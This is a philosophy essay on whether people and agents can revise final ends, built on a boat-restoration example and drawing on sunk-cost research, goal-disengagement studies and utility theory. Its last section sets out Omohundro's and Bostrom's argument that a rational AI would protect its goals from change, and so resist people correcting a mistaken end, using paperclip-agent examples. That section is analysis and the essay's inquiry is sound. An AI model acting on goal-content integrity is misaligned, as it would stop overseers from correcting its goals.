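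Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler version without tiles, in which the agent scored by reaching the holes. They varied how fast the world changed, how long planning took, and how many steps of a plan the agent carried out before it reconsidered. A bold agent finished its plan before reconsidering, and a cautious one reconsidered after every step. They measured success as the share of the available points the agent scored.

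Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time confirming plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when it changed quickly, because they noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared or a better one had appeared. Kinny and Georgeff also found that agents that stuck to their plans did better if they reconsidered when the hole they were heading for disappeared.

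The last result supports Bratman's view that a person should leave a plan alone until something important happens. On this view, the woman shouldn't reopen the question every weekend, but she should when she lifts the cabin floor and sees the frames. The experiments are less informative about final ends. Each hole was only a means of scoring points. The agents reconsidered which hole to head for, but they never had to consider whether the points were worth having.

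## How people respond when a goal becomes costly

The woman should ignore the fifteen weekends she has already spent on the boat. Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments to see whether people ignore such costs, and many have concluded that people persist too long. Others have studied people who give up their goals and seem to suffer less as a result. Both kinds of research bear on whether people revise their ends, but many of the experiments record only how people spend their money or time, and a person can stop spending money on something she still wants.

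### Putting more money into a failing choice

In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw published an experiment on business students who played an executive at a struggling company. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), who later repeated the experiment using his materials, describe its design in *Escalation Bias*. Each student gave $10 million for research and development to one of two divisions. The students then read that five years had passed and that they had another $20 million to split as they liked. Half of them learned that the division they had chosen was still declining while the other had recovered. The rest learned the reverse.

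Students who had chosen a division that then failed gave it 64.8 per cent of the new money, or about $13 million, while those whose choice had succeeded gave theirs 46.0 per cent, or about $9.2 million. The tendency to favour a failing division was weaker when somebody else had made the first decision. Psychologists call this tendency escalation of commitment, and a common explanation is that people want to justify what they have already done.

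Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students couldn't work out which division would earn more from the next dollar, so they could have defended either choice. A division in trouble might need the money more. The effect of responsibility is harder to defend, because knowing who made the first decision doesn't help anyone predict profits.

Staw's result has been hard to replicate. Armstrong and colleagues ran seven comparisons with 365 business students, changing the investment to advertising or product design. On average, the students gave their original choice 54.1 per cent of the money after bad news and 55.2 per cent after good news. In five of the seven comparisons, the difference was in the opposite direction to Staw's. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry on Staw's paper in an online atlas of replications, lists one failed attempt and one with mixed results. In the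 failed attempt, people gave more to projects that were doing well, regardless of who had chosen them. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, reports partial support for Staw. People probably do escalate in some conditions, but Staw's percentages can't be taken as typical.

When people do escalate, it may be partly because they misjudge the evidence. Schultze and colleagues (2012) found that people responsible for a failing choice interpreted the information they had found as more favourable to reinvesting than other people did, although they hadn't gone looking for information in its favour. This interpretation accounted for part of the effect. Hume would call it a false judgment about the means, since these people may want the same thing as everyone else.

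### Theatre tickets and an obsolete plane

Staw's students handled imaginary money, but Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, describe an experiment with real customers at Ohio University's theatre. The first sixty people to ask for a season ticket were charged $15, $13 or $8 at random. The seller told the discounted buyers that the lower price was a promotion. Arkes and Blumer left out six people who were buying as couples, then counted colour-coded ticket stubs after each of the ten plays.

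| Price paid | Buyers | Average tickets used, first five plays | Average tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

Once they had their tickets, all three groups could see the same plays at no further cost. Yet in the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used about 0.8 more tickets each than the others. In the second half, the groups didn't differ reliably.

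This result is weaker than its reputation suggests. Arkes and Blumer tested only for a difference in the direction they expected, and a test for a difference in either direction would have missed the usual threshold for significance. The people who paid $8 also went about as often as those who paid $13, although they stood to waste much less money. Still, when researchers have pooled many studies, the broader sunk-cost effect has held up better than Staw's experiment. The effect tends to fade with time when people are deciding whether to use something they have already bought, as it did at the theatre.

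The boat is more like another of Arkes and Blumer's cases, in which a person must spend more to finish something. They asked students to imagine running an airline that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90 per cent complete, a rival began selling a faster and cheaper plane. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last of the research money to finish. Only 10 of 60 would have spent the company's last $1 million on the plane if work on it hadn't yet started. Students also put the plane's chance of financial success at 41 per cent if the company had already invested and at 34 per cent if it hadn't, so some may have continued because they had become too hopeful.

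The economist Richard Thaler explained how money already spent can make people persist with a plan even without false hope. Suppose two friends have tickets to a football game and a blizzard begins. One won his ticket and the other paid $16 for his. Each would pay $9 to avoid the storm. If each extra dollar lost hurts less than the one before, a loss of *x* dollars might feel as bad as √*x*. Let the game be worth 3 on the same scale. For the man with the free ticket, going is worth 3 − √9 = 0, so he doesn't mind whether he goes. For the man who paid, going is worth 3 − √(16 + 9) = −2, but staying at home is worth −√16 = −4. He goes, although he likes football no more than his friend does, because the $16 he has already lost makes the storm bother him less.

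Arkes and Blumer think people mainly want to avoid seeming wasteful. They asked students to imagine having cooked two identical dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and being able to eat only one. Most had no preference, but 21 would have eaten the $5 dinner and only 2 the $3 one. A follower of Hume could say that these 21 had a further end of avoiding wasting money. If so, they were pursuing it badly, since they would have spent $8 whichever dinner they threw away.

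It is less clear whether people treat effort the same way. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) report that a series of direct replications failed to reproduce an apparent sunk-cost effect for mental work. They add that earlier research on effort had tested only whether people use what they have already worked for, not whether they continue with something unfinished. The woman may therefore feel less pressure to continue after fifteen weekends of sanding and sawing than she would after spending the equivalent in cash.

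### Letting a goal go

*How much do people revise their goals* (Theobald et al., 2025) reviewed 28 studies and found that people raise their goals after success and lower them after failure. They tended to move a goal further when the gap between goal and performance was larger, with a correlation of 0.51. Much of this seems to depend on how capable people believe they are. A runner who changes her target from forty-five minutes to fifty probably wants a fast time as much as ever, but no longer believes she can finish in forty-five.

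The psychologist Carsten Wrosch and his colleagues study what people do when a goal is out of reach. They call giving up the goal "goal disengagement" and taking up another "goal reengagement." Other psychologists have studied the period before someone gives up, which they call an "action crisis." Setbacks accumulate, and the person becomes dejected, loses faith in the goal, and starts to weigh the costs and benefits of continuing. On this account, people stop taking a goal for granted when pursuing it goes badly, much as Dewey thought.

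Riddell and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*, pooled 1,421 effect sizes from 235 studies of goal adjustment. People in an action crisis were more likely to disengage, with a correlation of 0.36 across seven studies. Disengagement also correlated with negative feedback about whether the goal suited them (0.45) and with seeing the situation as a threat (0.42), but each figure rests on only three studies. When Riddell and colleagues combined everything that makes a goal less attractive or harder to reach, the correlation fell to 0.14, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the differences between people in disengagement.

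Even the figure for action crises may overstate the support for the theory. Questionnaires on action crises typically include questions about whether a person has thought of giving up her goal, so we would expect the answers to predict giving up. Unpleasant moods, by contrast, had no reliable link with disengagement.

People who disengaged more readily reported less stress (a correlation of −0.25), less anxiety (−0.21) and less depression (−0.14), but they weren't reliably happier or more satisfied with their lives. People who found new goals did report greater wellbeing (0.26). Giving up a goal seems to relieve distress, but greater wellbeing seems to come from having something else to do. This would fit Schmidtz's view that people need something to live for, and it suggests that the woman will do better if she finds something to replace the boat than if she only sells it.

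Riddell and colleagues rate the evidence as low to moderate in quality. Only about 36 per cent of the studies followed people over time or ran an experiment. The rest were one-off surveys, in which disengagement may be linked to lower distress because calm people find it easier to let go of a goal. The results also varied widely between studies, and there were signs that journals had favoured striking ones. The link between disengagement and lower distress remained, at −0.12, when the analysis excluded the one-off surveys.

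### Stopping without ceasing to care

A person can give up pursuing a goal and keep wanting it. Riddell and colleagues mention someone who stops looking for a romantic partner and turns to self-improvement, but who may still not have let go of the original goal years later. The reverse also happens, as when a student who no longer cares about law goes on attending lectures. According to the theories they review, both states are bad for people. The common measures differ in how well they can detect them:

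| Measure | What it records | Does it show that someone has stopped valuing the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Staw's second investment | Money given to the earlier choice | No, only how far she continues |
| Theatre ticket stubs | Attendance | No, only how far she continues |
| Goal revision in Theobald and colleagues' review | The level a person aims for | No, since she may want the same thing and expect less |
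| Action crisis questionnaire | Doubts and thoughts of quitting | No, since she may decide to carry on |
| Goal Adjustment Scale | How easily people say they reduce effort and give up commitment | Partly, but it mixes this with stopping |

The Goal Adjustment Scale, developed by Wrosch and his colleagues, supplied 64 per cent of the pooled results on disengagement. People report how they usually react when they have to stop pursuing an important goal, so the scale measures a general tendency and doesn't track what happens to any particular goal. Giving up a commitment is also different from ceasing to value something. A dancer who retires with a bad knee may no longer be committed to dancing but still love it as much as ever.

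Reengagement can also mean different things: finding another way to reach the same higher goal, settling for a reduced version of the old goal, or adopting a new higher goal. The woman reengages whether she charters a boat, patches up the hull for calm days or takes up the cello. Only the cello clearly gives her a new end, and even then she might have chosen it because she wanted an absorbing hobby all along.

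These studies make it very plausible that people give up ends as well as means, since some people say they have let a goal go completely. However, they provide little evidence about final ends specifically. Some research suggests that people find it harder to give up goals that express their own interests or identity, which one would expect if those goals are more often final. But when Riddell and colleagues pooled the evidence, no single goal-strengthening factor reliably predicted whether people would hold on to a goal.

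To tell whether someone has lost a final end, researchers would have to remove the cost of pursuing it, as the stranger's free offer does for the woman. They would also have to find out whether reasoning led to the loss.

### Sour grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster built his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) around the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when it has adjusted to what a person can get without her controlling or noticing the change. The adjustment spares her the frustration of wanting what she can't have. He contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended.

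Elster also distinguishes adaptive preferences from convenient beliefs. A man who misses a promotion may tell himself that his superiors fear his talent, which misreads the situation, or he may decide that the top job isn't worth having, which changes what he wants. Read literally, the fable gives the fox only a false belief about how the grapes taste. Hume's account of the disappointing fruit already covers that case, but the man who no longer wants the job is harder for it to explain.

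Suppose the woman gives up the boat and starts to think that sailing was always rather dull. She learned from the rot how much the boat would require of her, but nothing about what sailing is like, so she is probably consoling herself. If she concludes instead that no hobby deserves all of a parent's weekends for two years, the rot is relevant, because it made the hobby so demanding.

One of Elster's tests is whether the preference reverses when the person's options do. Someone who moves to the country, comes to prefer it, and prefers the city again as soon as he moves back has probably just got used to each place. If he had learned from living in both, his preference should last. The test is harder to apply when the obstacle is a cost. If a stranger offers to finish the boat for free, the woman can sensibly accept, even if she gave it up for excellent reasons. If she suddenly found sailing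 thrilling again, that would be better evidence that her preference had just followed her options.

She could also ask whether she would still hold her new opinion after looking honestly at how she formed it. If she sees that she decided boats were dull the same afternoon she found the rot, and did so because it hurt less, she has reason to distrust the opinion, though it might still be true.

Costs can also distort her values in the other direction. Arkes and Blumer cite experiments in which people who had put effort into an unpleasant task came to rate it more highly. They doubt that this explains the sunk-cost effect, since investors seldom grow fond of losing investments. But it is easier to grow fond of a boat, and fifteen weekends of work may have made hers seem better than it was. If so, her enthusiasm before the rot was no more trustworthy than her indifference afterwards.

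Researchers can show that people choose badly by their own standards. Arkes and Blumer asked 61 students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 one for the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy the cheaper trip more. More than half (33) chose the expensive trip. If they were skiing for pleasure, that was a mistake, whether or not pleasure was a good reason to ski. The relief people feel after giving up a goal is weaker evidence that they were right to stop wanting it, because people can also feel better after persuading themselves that something they can't get isn't worth having.

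Riddell told Curtin University that researchers next need to find out when people should stick with their goals and when they should change course, without giving up too early. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) likewise treats abandoning a successful course too soon as a common and costly error. Researchers can count the money when the end is profit, but if the end itself is in doubt, they might ask people years later whether they are glad they changed. The change may have altered how those people judge, which is also the weakness of Dewey's test.

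## How utility theory represents a change of end

A utility function ranks complete outcomes, so it doesn't value an end separately from its costs. The outcome in which the woman gets the boat includes everything that comes with it, such as an empty savings account and two years of missed matches. Her ranking therefore already takes into account every cost she foresees.

Suppose she values everything in thousands of pounds, and a finished boat is worth 40 to her. Restoring it costs 20 if the frames are sound and 60 if they are rotten, and both figures include her weekends. Her utility function is then:

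| Complete outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| She restores a sound boat | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| She restores a rotten boat | 40 − 60 = −20 |
| She leaves the boat alone | 0 |

At the outset she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of rot. The restoration therefore costs 24 on average, and starting is worth 40 − 24 = 16. When she finds the rot, its probability rises to 1 and restoring the boat is worth −20, so she drops the plan. (To keep the sums simple, suppose she has spent next to nothing by then.)

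Only the probability has changed, and she could have worked out from the table before she started that she would stop if she found rot. Utility theory represents a change of means in the same way, as a new estimate of what each action will lead to.

### Restoring the cost

A man in the next shed is working on the same kind of boat. He began with the same numbers and has found the same rot, but while working he has come to value a finished boat at only 15. He stops too, and to an onlooker the two cases look the same, since each man has left a hull under a tarpaulin.

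Now suppose a maritime trust offers each of them a grant of 40, which brings the cost back down to 20.

| Cost to the owner | Woman (boat worth 40) | Neighbour (boat worth 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 60, after the rot | −20, stops | −45, stops |
| 20, with the grant | 20, resumes | −5, doesn't resume |
| 0, if someone else pays for everything | 40, resumes | 15, resumes |

The grant reveals a difference that an offer to finish the boat for free would hide, because the neighbour still likes boats a little and would accept a free one. To find out whether an end has weakened, a tester should return the cost to what it was when the person took the project on. This test still misses smaller changes, since someone whose valuation had fallen from 40 to 25 would resume at a cost of 20. The tester could detect those by finding the smallest grant that gets each person back to work, which is just over 20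 for the woman and just over 45 for her neighbour.

The grant may itself change what the owners are choosing. An owner who wanted to restore a boat with her own money can't do that with a trust's money. The test would also fail to detect an adaptive preference of the kind Elster describes if an owner stopped caring about her boat in October and started caring again when the money arrived.

### Learning what a finished boat is like

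Stigler and Becker would deny that the neighbour's tastes have changed. Suppose a finished boat was always worth 45 to him if he would sail it every weekend and 15 if he would leave it on its mooring. At the start he thought there was a five in six chance that he would sail it, so a finished boat was worth 45 × 5/6 + 15 × 1/6 = 40 to him on average. After months in the shed, he is convinced that he would leave it on its mooring. His valuation therefore drops to 15, although he values each outcome as he did before.

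On this account he still turns down the grant. So the restored-cost test can distinguish bad news about the cost from a fall in the value of the finished boat, but it can't show whether that value fell because he learned something or because he stopped caring.

Stigler and Becker treat advertising in much the same way. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that advertisers create new desires. Stigler and Becker reply that an advertisement makes people believe, rightly or wrongly, that a product will give them more of something they already want, such as prestige. On this account, the neighbour wanted contentment all along. He might have got the idea from a sailing magazine that boat owners are contented, and learned otherwise in the shed.

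Stigler and Becker call their hypothesis that tastes stay constant "trivial", because it only tells economists to apply ordinary economic reasoning as widely as they can. But it can lead to predictions when combined with other assumptions. Suppose each dose of heroin makes it harder to get euphoria from later doses, and users' demand for euphoria isn't very sensitive to its price. Then users will take more and more heroin while enjoying it less, and a tax on the drug will barely reduce their use. If either prediction turned out to be false, an economist could replace the assumptions about doses and demand and still hold that tastes are constant.

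Opponents of Hume can also use the neighbour's sums. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, discusses the view that outcomes have objective values, and that a person's utility for an outcome is the average of the values it might have, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. On that view, the neighbour first thought it probable that a finished boat was objectively worth 45, and has since learned that it is worth 15. He has discovered that the boat didn't merit his devotion, which Hume's followers say nobody can discover. Pettigrew thinks this view requires an implausibly strong belief in objective value. The sums are the same whether the neighbour learned what he would enjoy or what boats are worth, so they can't show which side is right.

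### Whether behaviour could refute a fixed utility function

Suppose that in March a man wants to finish building a boat, in June he loses interest, and in September he wants to finish it again. If utilities can be assigned to whole histories, finishing the boat in March and finishing it in September are different outcomes, and he can consistently rank them differently. One fixed utility function can then represent him, even though his values seem to change. A theorist can always construct a function that he maximizes, whatever he does, by assigning 1 to the history he actually lives through and 0 to every other.

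If utility theory lets any difference between histories matter to a person, no record of his choices could refute it. It also cannot predict his choices, since the theorist has to wait for them before she can write down his utility function. To predict anything, she has to say in advance which differences between histories can matter to him. His behaviour can then refute the combination of her theory and that restriction.

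Dietrich and List argue in *Where do preferences come from?* (2010) that if every change of preference comes from new information, the agent must already have given some probability to whatever he later comes to believe, so he can't have been unaware of it. His switches are also hard to explain, because learning rules possibilities out and doesn't bring them back. The theorist needs separate sets of outcomes for March, June and September, and has to suppose that the man had beliefs and preferences about all of them from the start. Dietrich and List find this psychologically implausible and argue that it keeps preferences simple only by making the agent's mind enormously complicated.

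Information also can't explain a change that the agent fully expects. If the neighbour is certain in May that the finished boat will be worth only 15 to him by August, and he expects to change his mind only by learning something, he should value it at 15 already. If he still values it at 40 in May, he is predicting a change in his values.

Dietrich and List give the example of a man fighting alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he expects that he would want wine once inside. A defender of fixed preferences can explain his behaviour with one unchanging ranking, in which staying out is better than drinking, and drinking is better than sitting miserably with a glass of water. But suppose he pays the barman to refuse him wine, then goes in to see his friends. The defender can reply that being refused a drink is less miserable than turning one down. That may be true, but she can keep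 the theory only by adding a new kind of outcome for each awkward case.

Whether there is a fact for her to get wrong depends on what utilities are. Pettigrew distinguishes constructivists from realists. Constructivists derive an agent's utility function from the agent's preferences, while realists think that utilities measure how much the agent values things and that preferences follow from them. If two functions fit all the neighbour's preferences equally well, a constructivist has little reason to ask which is really his. A realist can ask this and use evidence beyond his preferences, such as what he says about the boat and whether he still slows down when he passes a harbour. The dispute over whether reasoning can change ends makes much more sense on the realist view.

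### Costs nobody had thought of

The woman's table covers only outcomes she had thought of. Suppose she learns in the third month that old boat paint often contains lead, and that sanding it could poison her children. This had never occurred to her, so she had not given it any probability, even a low one.

Karni and Vierø (2010) model such discoveries in *Reverse Bayesianism*. Becoming aware of something new multiplies the possibilities a person considers, whereas ordinary learning rules some out. Karni and Vierø define a state of the world by the consequence each available act would have in it. Two acts and two consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine, and discovering a third act instead raises it to eight. One of their examples is Columbus, who could allow for shipwreck, turning back or reaching India, but not for finding a new continent.

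After a discovery, a person's new utility function extends her old one, and the old states keep their relative probabilities, if her preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility and two further assumptions. The first is that the discovery doesn't alter how she ranks gambles over the consequences she already knew about. The second is that her preferences stay the same between acts that differ only in the states she already had in mind.

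The woman thought sound frames nine times as likely as rot. If she now gives lead poisoning a probability of 20 per cent, the remaining 80 per cent must still divide nine to one, which gives 72 per cent for a boat with sound frames and no poisoning, and 8 per cent for one with rot and no poisoning. If an outcome in which the lead harms her children is worth −100, restoring the boat is worth 0.72 × 20 − 0.08 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −7.2, and she should stop. She would go back to work if a contractor stripped the paint safely for free. A finished boat is worth as much to her as before, so she has discovered a new cost rather than lost an end.

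The theory doesn't determine the 20 per cent or the −100. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine anyone's starting probabilities either. That is a fair reply about the 20 per cent, but the woman still couldn't have used her earlier utility function to decide what to do about the lead, because she had to work out how bad it would be.

Both assumptions can also fail. If she learns from the lead that the boat is older than she thought, rot becomes more likely, and the nine-to-one ratio should change. If thinking about the danger to her children makes boats in general seem less important, her ranking of the old consequences changes, which the model rules out.

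An agent who knows that she has overlooked things before may expect to do so again. In later work, Karni and Vierø (2016) let a decision maker assign a probability to discovering something she can't yet imagine, and a utility to whatever it turns out to be. The woman could then allow for nasty surprises before she started, even though she couldn't say what they would be.

### Preferences with gaps

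The woman may have no definite figure for what a finished boat is worth to her, although the calculations so far have used one. Pettigrew describes a theory that represents such a person by a set of utility functions and counts as her real preferences only those that all the functions share. If her functions assign the finished boat values from 30 to 70, they all rank restoring it above stopping when the cost is 20. When the cost is 60, some rank finishing higher and others rank stopping higher.

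She isn't indifferent between the two. If she were, a discount of 1 would be enough to decide between them, but her functions still disagree at 59. Theorists have no agreed rule for what she should do. A rule that permits only acts that are best on every function would exclude both finishing and stopping. If she may instead choose any act that is best on at least one function, she could stop in May, resume in June and stop again in July, and each decision would be permissible.

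Suppose she thinks about the boat for a month and concludes it is worth no more than 50. Her set of functions has narrowed, and she now has a reason to stop. She hasn't reversed any preference, because she had none between finishing and stopping at 60. Utility theory can represent her before and after the month, but it has no account of how she should have got from one set to the other. Richardson's theory of specification is an attempt to describe that month of thinking.

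Her decision may also help create her values. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how people's preferences change as they use AI systems, reports that people often value an option more after choosing it and value the rejected one less. Psychologists have found this mostly where preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with. If the woman gives up the boat while still unsure about it, doing so may make her value it less. Her response to a grant the following spring would then show what she thinks of the boat after stopping, which may differ from what she thought when she stopped.

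### Dietrich and List on motivating reasons

Economists have traced changes in preference to many sources. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) lists habit, satiation, maturation, conditioning and social influence, among others. Only some of these resemble learning. Dietrich and List's model allows preferences to change without new information and leaves out uncertainty.

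Only some of an option's properties motivate a person at a given time. Dietrich and List call these properties motivationally salient and call the set of them her motivational state, *M*. She also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. She prefers one option to another in state *M* if the first option's combination of salient properties ranks above the second's. Her preferences change when *M* changes, while her weighing relation stays the same.

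Suppose two properties can move the woman: that she restores the boat (R) and that she is at home at weekends (H). Say she ranks having both above H alone, H alone above R alone, and R alone above neither. Dietrich and List use a ranking of this form for cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. She has four options:

- **Mornings:** she restores the boat on Saturday mornings with her children (R and H).
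- **Every weekend:** she restores it alone and is never at home (R only).
- **Sell:** she sells the hull and stays at home (H only).
- **Second job:** she sells the hull and takes weekend work (neither).

| What moves her | Her preferences, best first |
|---|---|
| R only | Mornings and every weekend tie, then sell and second job tie |
| R and H | Mornings, sell, every weekend, second job |
| H only | Mornings and sell tie, then every weekend and second job tie |
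| Neither | All four tie |

At first only the boat motivates her, and she would rather work every weekend than sell. When her time at home also becomes salient, she would rather sell. She hasn't learned anything new, since she always knew that working in the shed kept her away from her children. If the boat then stops motivating her, she still prefers selling to working every weekend, so that choice doesn't reveal the change. But she no longer prefers working Saturday mornings to selling, so offering her the boat without the lost weekends does reveal it, just as restoring the cost does for the neighbour.

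Dietrich and List derive the single weighing relation from two axioms. Under the first, a person is indifferent between two options that have the same salient properties. Under the second, her preference between two options stays the same when a new property that neither has becomes salient. Dietrich and List prove that one weighing relation generates all her preferences exactly when they satisfy both axioms. The proof assumes that the properties shared by any two of her possible motivational states also form a possible state.

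They deliberately don't require her preference to stay the same when the new property belongs to both options. Suppose she prefers a racing boat to a day boat and then starts to consider that her children would be aboard. This is true of either boat, but it gives her a good reason to prefer the slower one.

The model can be tested only with further assumptions, but Dietrich and List show that modest ones are enough. For example, if no more than three properties can motivate a person at once, she can sort her options into at most eight levels of preference, because three properties have only eight combinations.

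Dietrich and List leave open what makes a property salient. It could be attention, understanding or an emotional response. They mention someone who has had gallstones and now chooses food for its healthiness rather than its richness. He may have thought carefully about his diet, or rich food may make him feel sick, and the model represents both cases in the same way. Dietrich and List allow theorists to add a standard for which properties ought to move a person. A theorist could then say that the woman was right to start attending to her weekends at home, but the standard would have to come from outside the model.

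A follower of Hume can accept the model, because the weighing relation could itself be given. Dietrich and List acknowledge that this relation can be read as a fixed preference over options as the agent perceives them, and suggest that psychologists may have to decide between the two readings. The model is less suited to someone who always had both the boat and her weekends at home in view and has come to weigh them differently. Dietrich and List also discuss a rival model by Dick de Jongh and Fenrong Liu, in which preferences change because the agent's priorities among properties change. That model fits her better, but it provides nothing stable from which to predict the change.

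*An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021) adapts a theory of how people should revise their beliefs and applies it to preferences. Suppose the woman prefers the boat to a cello and the cello to a motorbike, and then finds that she prefers the motorbike to the boat. She can't consistently keep all three preferences. On this approach, she accepts the new one and keeps as much of the old ranking as she can, using a ranking of the comparisons themselves to decide which one to give up. This is a sensible way to restore consistency after a change of mind, but it provides no test of whether she had a good reason for the new preference.

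### Choosing for a later self

If people's values change, they sometimes have to make choices for a later self who will disagree with them. Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can join the police or become a conservation officer. She values conformity only slightly more than directing her own work, and conservation suits her fairly well. Police work would frustrate her as she is now, but it would probably teach her to value conformity more, and it would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. The numbers here are invented:

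| | By her present values | By the values she would have later |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 10 | 10 |
| Police | 4 | 11 |

A defender of fixed utilities could say that Aneri always values the same thing: getting what she wants at the time. She should then join the police, because that option has a utility of 11 and the alternative has 10. Pettigrew objects that this gives her present values too little weight, because it would require people to change their values radically whenever the new ones would be a little easier to satisfy.

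Pettigrew also imagines a writer, Chinara, who longs to have written a novel but knows she will stop caring about it once she finishes. She would never have a finished novel at a time when she wanted one. He thinks it can still be rational for her to write it, and he seems right, since people often work hard for things they expect to take for granted afterwards.

His own proposal is to take a weighted average of the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves. Leaving Aneri's past aside, let *w* be the weight on her later self. The police job is then worth 4(1 − *w*) + 11*w*, or 4 + 7*w*, which exceeds the 10 for conservation only if *w* is above 6/7. She should therefore choose conservation unless she gives almost all the weight to her later self.

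The same rule applies if the woman predicts that she will come to care less about the boat. Suppose the frames are sound, so that restoring it costs 20, but she expects to value the finished boat at only 15 in two years. Net of cost, the restoration is worth 20 to her now and −5 to her later self. She should start if her present self gets more than a fifth of the weight, so expecting an end to fade isn't always enough reason to drop it.

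The average makes sense only if both selves' utilities are on the same scale. Multiplying every number in a utility function by ten doesn't change the preferences it represents. But doing this only to Aneri's later values would make the police job look far better, even though neither self's preferences had changed. Pettigrew therefore needs a way to compare strength of feeling across times, just as he would to compare it between two people.

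Averaging can also give different answers depending on how finely one describes the outcomes. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Maura and Noni are thinking of seeing a film called *Washington*, which is either a biopic or a political drama. Maura assigns the biopic a utility of 3 and the drama −5, and Noni does the reverse. Each is 75 per cent confident that the film is the kind she likes, so each expects 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 from going and 0 from staying at home. If they average those expectations, they should go. But if they first average their utilities for each kind of film, both kinds have a utility of −1, and they should stay at home. Pettigrew admits that his rule for a single person's changing selves faces the same difficulty, but argues that it can be overcome.

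Utility functions also leave out why a person's values will change. Suppose two women value a boat at 40 now and expect to value it at 15 later. One expects to think harder about what she owes her children, and the other expects to be worn out. It seems reasonable for the first to defer to her later self and for the second to resist hers. In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, Spohn makes this kind of objection to economists' models in general, using examples in which one formal model fits two situations that call for different strategies. Pettigrew could give the two later selves different weights, but he would need a reason from outside their utility functions.

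## Whether a rational agent would protect its ends from change

A woman who expects exhaustion to make her stop caring about her boat in two years might act now to keep her interest alive. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI system would similarly protect almost any final end it had. If they are right, a system with a mistaken end would have a reason to stop people from correcting it.

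### Judging a new end by the old one

Suppose an AI agent's only final end is to make paperclips, and it acts in two steps. First, it can keep this end or swap it for making staples. Then it runs a factory. If it has kept its end, it will make 100 paperclips. If it has swapped, it will make 200 staples, plus 10 paperclips for its own paperwork.

At the first step the agent still wants only paperclips, so it compares 100 paperclips with 10 and keeps its end. The 200 staples don't count in favour of swapping, even though the agent would be pleased with them afterwards.

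Bostrom calls an agent's protection of its ends from change "goal-content integrity" and restricts it to final ends, since an intelligent agent will drop an instrumental end as soon as it finds a better means. He thinks protecting final ends may matter more than survival to a software agent, because the agent can copy itself. If its final end is to make paperclips, a copy with the same end will make just as many as the original.

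Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", meaning they will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge. Nobody has a drive to file their tax returns, though most people have good reason to. The agent in the example needs no attachment to its end beyond wanting paperclips. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* states the two relevant conditions, which are that the agent cares only about maximizing its utility function and that it is intelligent enough to predict which actions would alter that function.

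### When the same reasoning favours a change

An agent can lose more by protecting an end than by letting it change. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billion dollars would help most people pursue their ends, but few try to make that much because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. Suppose a rival will force the paperclip agent to swap unless it builds defences, and the defences use up enough steel for 95 paperclips. The agent will then make 5 paperclips if it builds them and 10 if it doesn't, so it should let the rival win. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that the rival will try, the agent should use at most 0.1 × 90 = 9 paperclips' worth of steel on defences that are sure to work.

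Bostrom lists four other factors that can lead an agent to change its own final ends. An agent whose ends are visible to others may lose business if they can't trust it, so it could adopt keeping its promises as a final end. Others may also have preferences about what it wants, which can give it a reason to change. It may have a final end about its own ends, such as becoming compassionate. And some ends take too much memory or processing to be worth storing.

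Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives an example of pressure from others. A more powerful AI system that wants to preserve ecosystems kidnaps the paperclip agent, reads its code and orders it to adopt the same end. If the agent refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the agent obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The agent obeys because that leads to more paperclips. Häggström notes that an agent might refuse if it followed functional decision theory, a recent proposal partly meant to protect agents from such blackmail.

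The storage exception concerns cost directly. Suppose a long section of the agent's utility function specifies the value of paperclips made on the moon, and storing it uses computing power that could produce 2 more paperclips. There is a one in a thousand chance that the agent will ever need the section for a decision, and not having it then would lose the equivalent of 500 paperclips. Deleting the section therefore gains 2 paperclips and loses 0.5 on average, so the agent should delete it. But this is the cost of having an end, not of pursuing it. Like Fehige's reason for giving up a hopeless longing, the agent's reason for deleting the section has nothing to do with whether moon-made paperclips are worth making.

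Gallow describes an agent that can achieve its end only by changing it. The agent wants to push the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pushing the left button makes it want only to push the right one, and pushing the right button makes it want only to push the left one. If it has ten pushes and follows its desires, it will alternate and push the left button five times. To keep its present desire, it would have to push the right button every time, so it would never do what it wants.

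In all these cases the agent still judges the change by its present end. So the basic claim is that an agent will do whatever best serves its present end, which usually includes protecting that end from change.

Bostrom accepts that people often let their ends drift. Someone may decide to have a child while expecting to value the child in ways she doesn't yet. Bostrom suggests that she may want to become a person who cares for someone else in that way, or want a role that brings the change. On either explanation, the change serves an end she already has, so her choice is consistent with the argument that a rational agent would protect its ends. This may be right about many parents, but others probably decided to have a child without asking how it would change their ends.

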